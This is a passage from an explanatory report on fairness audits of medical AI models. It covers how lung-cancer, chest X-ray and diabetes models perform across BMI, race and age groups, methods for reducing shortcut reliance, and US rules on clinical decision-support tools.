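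Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, had almost exactly this number of cases in one group. They audited three models that estimate lung cancer risk, using 5,911 CT scans from an American screening trial. Only 28 of the scans showing cancer came from Black participants. At a threshold with 90% specificity overall, one model, Venkadesh21, flagged 11 of these 28 scans (39%), compared with 69% of the scans showing cancer in White participants. The interval for Black participants ran from 23% to 59%.

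The model's AUC was 0.82 for Black participants and 0.89 for White participants. This difference was not statistically significant, so testing only AUC would have revealed no clear problem. The gap in sensitivity also depended on the threshold. At a lower threshold used in a screening protocol, sensitivity was 75% for Black participants and 89% for White participants, and the intervals overlapped.

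Gaur and colleagues then checked whether differences in health explained the gap. Among participants with high blood pressure, only 16 scans from Black participants showed cancer, and the model flagged three of them. The gap persisted, but there were too few cases to examine several explanations at once. The researchers also made 63 comparisons of sensitivity, across seven characteristics, three thresholds and three models, so a striking result in any one of them could be partly due to chance.

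### Audits by BMI

A study from July 2026 shows that an audit by BMI can look reassuring yet omit the most important measure. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing neural network designed to detect type 2 diabetes from ordinary chest X-rays. A hospital could use it to find undiagnosed diabetes in people X-rayed for other reasons. The test covered 39,908 patients at a medical centre in Chicago, 26% of whom had type 2 diabetes. The network had an AUC of 0.792 overall, compared with 0.609 for BMI alone.

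| BMI | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 25 to 30 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Above 30 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The network was best at ranking lean people by risk and worst at ranking people with obesity. A calibration slope above 1 means observed risk rises faster than predicted risk, so the network probably underestimates the risk of the lean people with the highest scores. The slope does not show whether the average prediction for a group is right.

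Lagari and colleagues did not report sensitivity by BMI, so their results do not show whether the network misses more lean people with diabetes. The published AUCs are consistent with a large difference in sensitivity. If scores followed a bell curve and were one standard deviation lower in lean people, a single threshold could find 72% of cases among people with obesity and 44% among lean people.

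Earlier work on the network found that it relies mainly on fat in the centre of the chest and partly on fat in the upper abdomen, so an X-ray might reveal a risk that BMI misses in someone like the 68-year-old woman. Adding the network's score to BMI, age, sex, race and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation raised the AUC from 0.766 to 0.808.

However, the labels limit what this audit can establish. Lagari and colleagues counted people as having diabetes if they had a recorded diagnosis, a prescription for a diabetes drug or an HbA1c of at least 6.5%. Only a small, unrepresentative share of patients had an HbA1c test, so some lean people with undiagnosed diabetes were probably labelled as not having diabetes.

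The lung-cancer audit did report sensitivity by BMI, and lighter people had a different problem there. Gaur and colleagues divided participants at a BMI of 25, and the table uses thresholds at which each model detects 90% of cancers overall. Sybil is a neural network that analyzes the whole scan, while Venkadesh21 analyzes only the area around each nodule (a small growth in the lung). PanCan2b is a logistic regression that British guidelines recommend for assessing nodules.

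| | AUC: BMI below 25 | AUC: 25 or more | Sensitivity: below 25 | Sensitivity: 25 or more | False alarms: below 25 | False alarms: 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 38% | 32% |
| Sybil | 0.81 | 0.86 | 89% | 92% | 54% | 47% |
| PanCan2b | 0.73 | 0.81 | 88% | 91% | 61% | 53% |

All three models gave more false alarms to people with a lower BMI but found a similar share of cancers in lighter and heavier people, so the harm is unnecessary follow-up rather than missed disease. In the screening data, as in several other studies, lung cancer was more common in lighter people. Lighter people have a lower average risk of diabetes, so a diabetes model that similarly relied on body size would tend to miss cases among them.

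Gaur and colleagues also tested whether emphysema, which damages the air sacs of the lungs, could explain the gap. It appeared in the scans of 47% of participants with a lower BMI and 32% of the others, and Sybil performed worse in people who had it. Among people with emphysema, Sybil's AUC was 0.78 for those with a lower BMI and 0.81 for the others, and the difference was no longer close to significant. PanCan2b's gap did not shrink in the same way, as its AUCs for these two groups were 0.68 and 0.80.

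Emphysema therefore seems to explain part of the gap for Sybil but not for PanCan2b. The evidence for Sybil is modest, because its AUC gap only fell from 0.05 to 0.03 and comparing fewer people makes any gap less likely to be significant. Gaur and colleagues considered the extra false alarms less of an ethical concern than the racial gap in Venkadesh21, because the false alarms were linked to real differences in disease.

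### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined networks trained on three large X-ray collections and one combined collection. The networks consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients, classifying people with a disease as healthy. The affected groups included female, Black and Hispanic patients, younger patients, and patients insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes.

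Later research suggests that the shared threshold causes much of this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) studied models that learn from both X-rays and text. Underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis (reporting disease in a healthy person). A single threshold would produce this pattern if one group's scores were generally higher than another's.

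Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested this explanation more systematically in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image-processing networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each model used the same threshold for all patients. They then measured the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest results.

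Such a gap is nearly always above zero, even if a model works equally well for everyone, because some groups will do better than others by chance. To estimate the gap that chance alone would produce, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of patients, keeping each patient's X-rays together because images of the same person resemble one another. Treating every image as a separate patient would have made the estimated gap in false alarms less than half as large. The table gives results for the two hospital collections that record race.

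| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

Within each hospital, the models ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, as far as the test could detect, but often gave some groups more false alarms. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. The gaps in false alarms remained common when the researchers compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same view. These gaps also appeared in models built on networks trained with racially balanced data, and even on a network with random weights.

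No difference in sensitivity between racial groups was significant within either hospital, so the study does not directly confirm that the models miss more disease in one racial group. Gaps in sensitivity are harder to detect because fewer images show a given finding than lack it. Small AUC gaps could also have gone undetected, since in MIMIC-CXR a gap typically had to reach about 0.08 before the test would detect it. Ranking was also a problem for age, with significant AUC gaps between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, even within hospitals.

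Pooling patients from different hospitals can create misleading performance gaps between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all patients, 40 models had a significant AUC gap between racial groups, but none had one within either hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and about three quarters of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. An audit by BMI could go wrong in the same way if one clinic treats mostly heavier patients and another mostly lean ones.

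### Body size as a cue in X-rays

An audit can find a performance gap without explaining it. Gaur and colleagues found that Sybil had an AUC of 0.88 in women and 0.81 in men, although 58% of its training data came from men. They suggested that a shortcut might be responsible, because earlier research had shown that Sybil could identify a person's sex, height and weight from a scan. The gap shrank when they compared men and women of similar height, but that does not show how Sybil uses height.

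Researchers have worried for several years that networks might use such information. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They trained networks to recognise personal characteristics from an X-ray, and reached an AUC of 0.91 for a BMI of 30 or more, 0.96 for sex and 0.97 for having a pacemaker. The BMI result is not surprising, because body fat is visible on an X-ray.

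Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether a network would use these cues to diagnose heart failure. For BMI, they selected training data in which obesity and heart failure matched perfectly, so a network could get every answer right by recognising obesity. They did the same for other characteristics. The test set contained 111 patients in whom heart failure was unrelated to any of these characteristics.

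Performance fell substantially when the training data artificially linked the disease to BMI, age, sex or race. For sex, the AUC was 0.66 with the link and 0.81 without it. A link to pacemakers caused no drop, but few patients had a pacemaker. In the most extreme cases, a network often learned to predict the characteristic instead of the disease.

This experiment shows that a network can use BMI as a shortcut, but BMI and a disease rarely match perfectly in real data. When they do, the network cannot determine from the training set which of the two it should learn. Jabbour and colleagues also acknowledged that a link can be useful if it holds in other populations, as the link between BMI and type 2 diabetes generally does.

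One simple way to reduce the problem was to train the network first to recognise pneumonia in data without the artificial link, then retrain only its last layer to diagnose heart failure. When the training data linked heart failure to older age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A shortcut is harder to identify when an attribute can also help cause the disease. Brown and colleagues designed ShorT ("shortcut testing") for this situation. A model encodes an attribute if it contains information from which the attribute can be recovered. ShorT checks whether versions of a model that encode the attribute more strongly are also less fair.

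In their main example, a network looks for an effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and the attribute is age. The test has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the network that predicts age. During training, reward the network for representing age in some versions and penalise it for doing so in others.
2. Freeze each finished network and train a simple predictor to estimate age from its internal representation. The average error in years shows how strongly the network encodes age.
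3. Measure how the network's errors change with age, separately for people with and without an effusion. The average size of these two trends is the measure of unfairness, with 0 meaning no trend.
4. Calculate the correlation between age error and unfairness across all the versions.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions, five from different random starting points for each of 25 settings. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The original effusion networks, trained with no reward or penalty for age, had an error of 11.9 years, so they had still learned something about age.

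The researchers checked the test by removing some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They also tested a network that detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and one that recognises skin conditions, including acne.

| Condition and attribute | Link in the training data | Correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | Patients with effusion 3.1 years older on average | −0.224 | Yes |
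| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years older | −0.668 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | Ages approximately matched | 0.116 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | Not altered | 0.469 | Yes |
| Acne and age | Patients with acne 18.6 years younger | −0.177 | No |

The negative correlation for age and the positive correlation for race can have the same meaning, because the researchers measured the encoding of age and race differently. For age, they used prediction error, which is lower when the network encodes age more strongly, so a negative correlation means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness. For race, they used the AUC of a predictor that distinguished Black from White patients. This AUC is higher when the encoding is stronger, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut.

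In the effusion experiments, the test detected a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data, as expected. The biased data produced a slightly higher AUC (0.901, compared with 0.882), so a developer who checked only overall performance would not have noticed that fairness had become much worse. For the enlarged heart, some versions of the network were fairer than the original and performed just as well, which supports the view that the original network's use of race was a shortcut.

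The acne result shows that a large gap does not have to come from a shortcut. The network was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, and it encoded age strongly. But making it encode age more or less strongly did not consistently change the gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that such gaps could have other causes, including a condition looking different in some patients, too few examples of those patients or less reliable labels. Diabetes in lean people could be hard to recognise for similar reasons, even if a model uses BMI properly.

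The correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075) for acne and −0.224 (p = 0.016) in the original effusion experiment, a smaller difference than the labels "not significant" and "significant" suggest. The acne experiment doesn't establish a shortcut, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. ShorT is also meant to detect shortcuts, not to measure how much harm they do.

### Why encoding does not prove use

Brown and colleagues' most useful comparison is between networks that encoded age about equally well. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Measuring how well a network encoded age would therefore not have helped a developer tell the fair networks from the unfair ones.

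A network must encode an attribute to use it as a shortcut, but it may also encode the attribute incidentally. An X-ray network that uses heart size or bone density may retain information about age even if age has little influence on its diagnosis. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi notes that many models can even detect a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do.

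*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, August 2026) supports the distinction between encoding a feature and using it. The researchers built several classifiers on top of the same X-ray network. Classifiers that used only the network's early layers encoded race least strongly, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for identifying racial groups, compared with about 0.95 for those that used only the late layers. But the early-layer classifiers had the largest performance gaps between groups.

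This evidence is less direct than evidence from ShorT, because early and late layers differ in much more than how strongly they encode race. Gupta and colleagues measured the gaps only by AUC, so their results do not show whether more cases were missed in one group than in another at a shared threshold.

A developer could apply ShorT to BMI in the diabetes network that Lagari and colleagues tested. This would mean adding an output that predicts BMI, training versions that encode BMI more or less strongly, and measuring the gap in sensitivity between lean and heavier people in each version. If weaker encoding narrowed the gap with little loss of overall performance, BMI would count as a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition. If it left the gap unchanged, the developer should look for another cause, such as too few lean people with diabetes in the training data.

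A logistic regression that takes BMI as a feature has no internal representation to alter. Its developer could instead fit versions with different weights on BMI and compare their errors in the same way.

Either test would need enough lean people with diabetes. Brown and colleagues warn that ShorT can give misleading results when some groups are small. With only 30 lean people with diabetes, each additional case the model detects raises sensitivity by 3.3 percentage points. Training 125 versions of the model would not solve this problem, because the developer would test them all on the same 30 people.

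## Ways to reduce reliance on a shortcut

A developer whose diabetes model performs poorly for lean or heavy patients can change its features, its training, its output scores or how the clinic uses those scores. The right choice depends on why the model performs poorly. Some fixes that work for a meaningless cue, such as a metal token on an X-ray, are unsuitable for a real risk factor such as BMI.

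### Dropping BMI

The simplest fix is to remove BMI from the model, but there are strong reasons to keep it. BMI costs almost nothing to measure. Excess weight helps to cause type 2 diabetes, so the association is more likely to hold in a new clinic than one that arose from how the data were collected. Adding BMI to age also raised the AUC for diabetes type from 0.82 to 0.90. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that when an attribute directly causes a disease, developers should match the model's reliance on it to its true effect instead of removing it.

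In the invented population of 10,000 adults, a model without BMI estimates a risk of 9% for lean people with the warning sign and 7% for everyone else. At a threshold of 5%, the clinic would test all 10,000 people. This would find every case, but testing the 3,200 lean people without the sign would take about 67 tests per case, more than the 20 this clinic accepts. At a threshold of 8%, the clinic would test only the 800 lean people with the sign and miss all 600 heavier people with diabetes.

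Removing a feature may also fail to remove the reliance, because a model can use other cues that correlate with the feature. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens with images by training networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, although neither habit is visible in a knee. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

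The networks could use differences between clinics and X-ray machines that happened to correlate with the patients' habits. Attempts to remove such cues had little success, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. In the article, Hill explained that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored.

A diabetes formula with eight features contains fewer substitutes for BMI than an X-ray does, but waist size and blood pressure could still replace some of the information in BMI. The model may improve if it relies on waist size instead, because waist size better indicates where fat is stored. A network that reads images is harder to control because it can estimate body size without being given BMI, as *RoentMod*, a paper on artificially modified chest X-rays, points out.

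### Measuring something closer to the disease

A developer can keep BMI and add a measurement that provides information BMI lacks. Good evidence supports this approach for distinguishing the types of diabetes, where adding the GAD antibody raised the sensitivity of the two-feature formula from 49% to 66%.

It is less useful for deciding whom to screen, as Mujahid and Penkova (2026) show in *Beyond Binary Classification*. They used data on 15,356 American adults from NHANES to classify people as having normal glucose, prediabetes or diabetes. They defined the groups by HbA1c and did not give the model that result. Their XGBoost model found 80% of people with diabetes and 65% of those with prediabetes. Fasting glucose influenced its predictions of prediabetes by far the most, followed by a feature combining age and BMI.

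A high fasting glucose is one of the criteria for diagnosing diabetes, so a clinic that already has the result has less need of a model to decide whom to test. The survey measured fasting glucose in only some participants, and the researchers gave everyone else the median value. A lean woman with undiagnosed diabetes and no glucose result would therefore appear to the model to have ordinary glucose, and its prediction would depend on her age, body size and other features.

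Scans can measure fat and muscle directly, and some patients are scanned for other reasons anyway. *Data-driven abdominal phenotypes of type 2 diabetes* (Remedios, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used abdominal CT scans of 1,728 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Software outlined eight structures, including the liver, the pancreas, muscle and the fat around the organs, and took 11 measurements of each. A model with these 88 measurements, age, sex and BMI had an AUC of only 0.74, so even detailed measurements of the abdomen do not replace a blood test.

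### Fitting separate models by BMI

A simple logistic formula gives each feature the same weight for everyone. Separate models for lean and heavier people let those weights differ, so a feature that matters mainly in lean people can get a larger weight in their model.

The researchers at Vanderbilt also fitted a separate model for each BMI group. The standard deviations measure how much the AUC varied across ten test samples.

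| | Patients | With type 2 diabetes | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one model | 1,728 | 596 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| BMI below 25 | 497 | 132 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| BMI of 25 to 30 | 611 | 193 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| BMI of 30 or more | 620 | 271 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

The separate models did not have higher AUCs than the single one, but this is not a fair comparison because the single model's AUC includes pairs of people from different BMI groups. Remedios and colleagues did not report how well the single model ranked lean people alone, or the models' sensitivity at a common threshold.

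The models relied on similar signs in every group, such as fatty muscle, older age and more fat around the organs, which weakens the case for separate models. Within the lean group, however, a lower BMI predicted diabetes. The researchers suggested that lean people with diabetes may have lost muscle. A formula with a single positive weight on BMI would wrongly predict less risk at lower BMI in this group, but a random forest or a formula that lets the effect of BMI vary could learn the correct pattern without splitting the data.

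Splitting the data also leaves fewer patients for each model. If the developer fits the penalised formula to only the 4,000 lean people in the invented population and keeps the same penalty, those with the warning sign still score 4% and the clinic still misses them. Reducing the penalty in proportion to the group's size raises their score to about 7%. A sharp boundary also means that two models could give quite different risk estimates to people with BMIs of 24.9 and 25.1.

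### Reweighting or constraining the training

Reweighting makes errors in a small group count for more during training. Suppose the developer of the penalised formula counts every lean person twice. The predicted risk for lean people with the warning sign then rises from 4% to 6.6%, so the clinic tests them and finds 72 more cases. The formula overestimates the risk for other lean people, at 2.7%, but this is still below the threshold for testing.

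If the developer uses no penalty and counts lean people five times only if they have diabetes, the predicted risk for lean people without the sign rises from 1.5% to 7%, and the clinic would test 3,200 more people to find 48 cases. Reweighting does not improve a formula that already fits every group correctly. It also cannot correct a wrong label, which requires something like a model of how people get diagnosed.

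Mujahid and Penkova tried reweighting on their diabetes and prediabetes model. Their standard version gave more weight to the less common diagnoses, and a second version also accounted for race and ethnicity. They compared recall (sensitivity) among people with prediabetes.

| Group | Change in recall for prediabetes |
|---|---|
| White | Rose |
| Other race, including Asian | Rose |
| Mexican American | About the same |
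| Black | Fell |
| Other Hispanic | Fell |

The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recall stayed about the same. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the test set had only 1,070 people with prediabetes across all five groups. Mujahid and Penkova call the analysis exploratory and conclude that reweighting alone raised recall in some groups and lowered it in others without evening it out. They did not test weights based on BMI.

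Developers can also constrain training so that error rates are similar in each group. For BMI, this could conflict with giving people accurate risks. In the invented population, correct predictions lead the clinic to test all heavier people and only the lean people with the sign, which finds 100% of heavier cases and 60% of lean ones. To make the sensitivities equal, the clinic would have to test many lean people at low risk or miss some heavier people with diabetes, and missing those cases would help no one.

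### Removing an attribute from the model's internal representation

A network that reads images may have no BMI input to remove or reweight, but a developer can discourage it from encoding an attribute. Adversarial training adds a second predictor that tries to recover the attribute from the network's internal representation, and trains the network to make that predictor fail. A related method, disentanglement, divides the representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the attribute. Training then minimises

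classification error + λ × dependence between the two parts,

where a larger λ forces the parts to share less information.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared these methods in February 2026. In one test, the researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In another, they trained networks to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image distortion as the shortcut. In both training sets, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. The researchers then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was unrelated to the diagnosis or matched the opposite diagnosis 95% of the time.

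The simplest method was rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations during training. The table gives the AUCs and the time needed to train on X-rays. Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of dependence.

| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed link | Eye scans, reversed link | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
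| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

On X-rays, rebalancing worked almost as well as the best methods and took the least time. But it left more information about sex in the part of the network meant for the disease. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from that part with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% when the researchers also used distance correlation and 50% by guessing.

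These gains probably overstate what the methods could do for diabetes, because the methods usually helped more when the shortcut was stronger. If a developer balanced the invented population so that half the people had diabetes, about 59% of heavier people would have it, a much weaker link than 95%. The developer must also know which shortcut to remove, and the network may then switch to another one, as with the knee X-rays.

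Body size is a cause of type 2 diabetes, so removing all information about it from a network, including BMI, may make the network's predictions worse for most people.

### Fairness at another hospital

A method that reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut at one hospital may not work at another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using standard training and five other methods. The networks detected three conditions, including an enlarged heart, or identified X-rays with no abnormality. The researchers measured differences in how often the networks missed disease by age, sex and race, then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections.

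With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Giving more weight to the group with the worst results, or using adversarial training, could close this gap at the Boston hospital with a similar AUC. But when networks identified X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

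A network's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness at other sites. In detecting fluid around the lungs, networks with smaller gaps between age groups in Boston nearly always had smaller gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). But for 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation was negative, so networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For three other combinations, the correlation was positive but weak.

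Using a model at a new hospital can increase its errors more for one group than another. One network trained on California X-rays wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues found smaller average gaps at new sites when they chose the networks that encoded the attribute least than when they chose those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gaps at new sites. These results are a good reason to prefer networks that encode race or sex weakly when those attributes should not affect the diagnosis, but a weaker reason to prefer weak encoding of BMI.

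Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, told MIT that hospitals should test models from elsewhere on their own patients, and train models on their own data when they have enough. Models trained locally also need checking, because local training seemed to increase the influence of body size in the model Brusini and colleagues built.

### Recalibrating each group

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen proposed correcting a network's scores without changing the network. They studied networks that detect a collapsed lung and use the chest drain as a shortcut. In the training data, most patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most others did not, so the networks learned a higher starting risk for anyone with a drain.

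Their method adjusts the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If r is the original risk, g is the rate of disease in the patient's group and t is the common rate chosen for both groups, the new risk is

(t/g) × r / [(t/g) × r + ((1 − t)/(1 − g)) × (1 − r)].

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and the developer sets t at 50%. Two patients, one with a drain and one without, each have an original risk of 50%. The new risk is 25% for the patient with a drain, because their X-ray looked less suspicious than is typical for that group. It is 75% for the patient without one.

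Kina and Petersen fitted a correction for each group on held-out images, using weights that made the disease equally common. They tested it on "typical" patients, who had both a collapsed lung and a drain or neither, and "atypical" patients, who had only one. The table shows AUCs for a network trained in the ordinary way and two classifiers built on large pretrained networks.

| | Typical, before | Typical, after | Atypical, before | Atypical, after |
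|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Before the correction, DenseNet ranked atypical patients worse than guessing would. Its improvement afterwards shows that it had learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drain had outweighed them. The correction also made the AUC much lower in typical patients. The two pretrained networks then did better on atypical patients than on typical ones, which suggests that the correction went too far.

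The test set contained only 100 images, 25 for each combination of lung condition and drain status, so an AUC of 0.73 could be off by about 0.14 either way. The method also requires the clinic to know whether each patient has a drain. If the shortcut were BMI, the information would be easy to get because clinics can measure it.

Reducing reliance on BMI is difficult mainly because diabetes really is more common in heavier people. In the invented population, the true rates are 10% for heavier people and 3% for lean people. Setting both to the overall rate of 7.2% would lower the estimated risk for heavier people from a correct 10% to 7.2%, and raise the estimate for lean people with the warning sign from a correct 9% to 20%. A clinic that tests people whose estimated risk is above 8% would then stop testing the heavier people, even though their true risk is 10%.

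Recalibrating each group to its own true rate makes more sense for diabetes, and adding race to a model works in a similar way. But matching only the average would not fix the penalised formula, because it would lower the predicted risk of all lean people from about 4% to 3%, even further below the 5% threshold. A more flexible correction could separate lean people with the sign from those without it, but their scores are so close (4.1% and 3.9%) that it would need data on many lean people.

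### Ordering a test when the evidence conflicts

A model can withhold a classification when the prediction is uncertain and recommend a test instead. Lynam and colleagues proposed a similar approach for antibody testing.

Their published results allow an estimate of the effect. Suppose a clinic treats patients with a predicted probability of type 1 above 50% as having type 1, treats those below 10% as having type 2, and orders a GAD test for the 287 people in between. If the accuracy that Shao and colleagues found holds for this group, the clinic would identify about 122 of the 179 people with type 1 (68%) and misclassify about 39 people with type 2. Adding the GAD result for everyone gave a similar sensitivity, but the clinic's approach would test only about a fifth of the patients.

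The 27 people with type 1 whose predicted risk is below 10% would still get no test. The 45-year-old man is probably one of them, because his age and BMI are close to the medians for type 2. The model's prediction for him is not uncertain, so a rule based on uncertainty will not help.

Patients with atypical presentations need a rule based on evidence that conflicts with the shortcut. For example, the clinic could order antibody tests for anyone with rapid weight loss or ketoacidosis, however low the model's probability of type 1 diabetes. The equivalent rule for screening would be to test glucose in every lean person with the warning sign. In the invented population, this would require 800 extra tests and find the 72 cases that the penalised formula misses.

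Such rules work only for conflicts someone has anticipated and recorded. Too many rules would bring back the unnecessary tests the model was meant to prevent. A negative antibody test can also give false reassurance, and a patient with ketoacidosis needs insulin immediately, whatever the model or the test shows.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it needs | Whom it may help | What it may worsen | Where researchers have tried it |
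|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | Few close substitutes | Patients with a misleading BMI | Accuracy for most people | Diabetes type, by comparing formulas with and without BMI; other cues in knee X-rays |
| Measure something closer to the disease | Extra tests or existing scans | Lean people with type 2 and heavy people with type 1 | Cost and missing data | Diabetes |
| Fit separate models | Enough cases in each BMI group | Groups with different warning signs | Reliability in small groups | Diabetes, by BMI |
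| Reweight or constrain training | Known groups and correct labels | A group with too little influence | Calibration or results in other groups | Diabetes by race; X-rays |
| Remove the attribute internally | A known shortcut with no legitimate role | Patients in whom a false cue misleads the model | Use of real risk factors | Images only |
| Recalibrate to a common rate | Group membership for every patient | Patients without the expected cue | Results in typical patients and true differences in risk | Chest X-rays only |
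| Abstain and order a test | A rule for conflicts and access to tests | Patients with evidence against the model's answer | Number of tests and delays | Proposed for diabetes type |

A developer can combine several of these repairs. To help the 68-year-old woman, the developer could give lean people more weight during training, and the clinic could test her glucose if she has a warning sign. For the 45-year-old man, reweighting a formula that contains only age and BMI would do little, and his doctor needs an antibody result.

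## What laws and reporting standards require

A developer can fix a model only after someone notices which patients it fails, and few laws require anyone to check. A hypothetical case shows what each rule covers. An American hospital that receives federal money uses patient-record software with a built-in diabetes score. The score combines age, BMI and blood pressure, and the software suggests a blood test for anyone who scores above a threshold. Nobody at the hospital knows that the score finds 90% of heavier people with undiagnosed diabetes but only 20% of lean ones, so it misses most patients like the 68-year-old woman with a BMI of 22.

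### The American rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health care on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulations, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". A hospital has three duties:

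- It must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. The regulation binds any organisation whose health programmes receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), as well as HHS itself and the insurance marketplaces. It covers tools that are not automated, such as paper questionnaires. A company that sells a tool usually has no duty under the regulation unless it also receives HHS money. In its explanation of the 2024 rule, HHS wrote, while discussing insurance plans, that organisations cannot use contracts to avoid their civil-rights obligations.

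BMI and body weight are not among the six characteristics the regulation lists. If the hospital simply tested everyone with a BMI of 25 or more, it would not have to identify that rule as a risk, because BMI does not measure any of the six. The hospital's score also uses age, which is one of them, so the hospital must identify the score and try to reduce any risk of discrimination, but the regulation does not treat being lean as a ground of discrimination.

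The hospital might still discover the problem indirectly, through an audit by race. Suppose half of its Asian patients with undiagnosed diabetes are lean, compared with a fifth of its White patients with the condition. The score then finds 55% of the Asian cases (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%) and 76% of the White cases (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%). The hospital could close this gap by lowering the threshold for Asian patients, but the score would still miss four out of five lean White patients with diabetes. The regulation's wording also leaves unclear whether such a gap counts as discrimination when it comes from BMI rather than race itself.

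Disability law offers heavy patients a little more protection. It covers people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and people whom others regard as having one. Severe obesity might qualify in some cases, but a BMI of 22 is not an impairment.

### What software developers must disclose

Until late December 2026, the hospital also has a right to information about its score. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals use certified software, according to a federal report that the California Department of Justice (2026) cites.

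ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists what a developer must disclose about any predictive tool it supplies with certified software. The 31 items, which ONC calls a model card, include the tool's funding, intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The requirement covers any tool that learns relationships from example data, whatever its level of risk (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), so it applies even to a logistic regression with three features.

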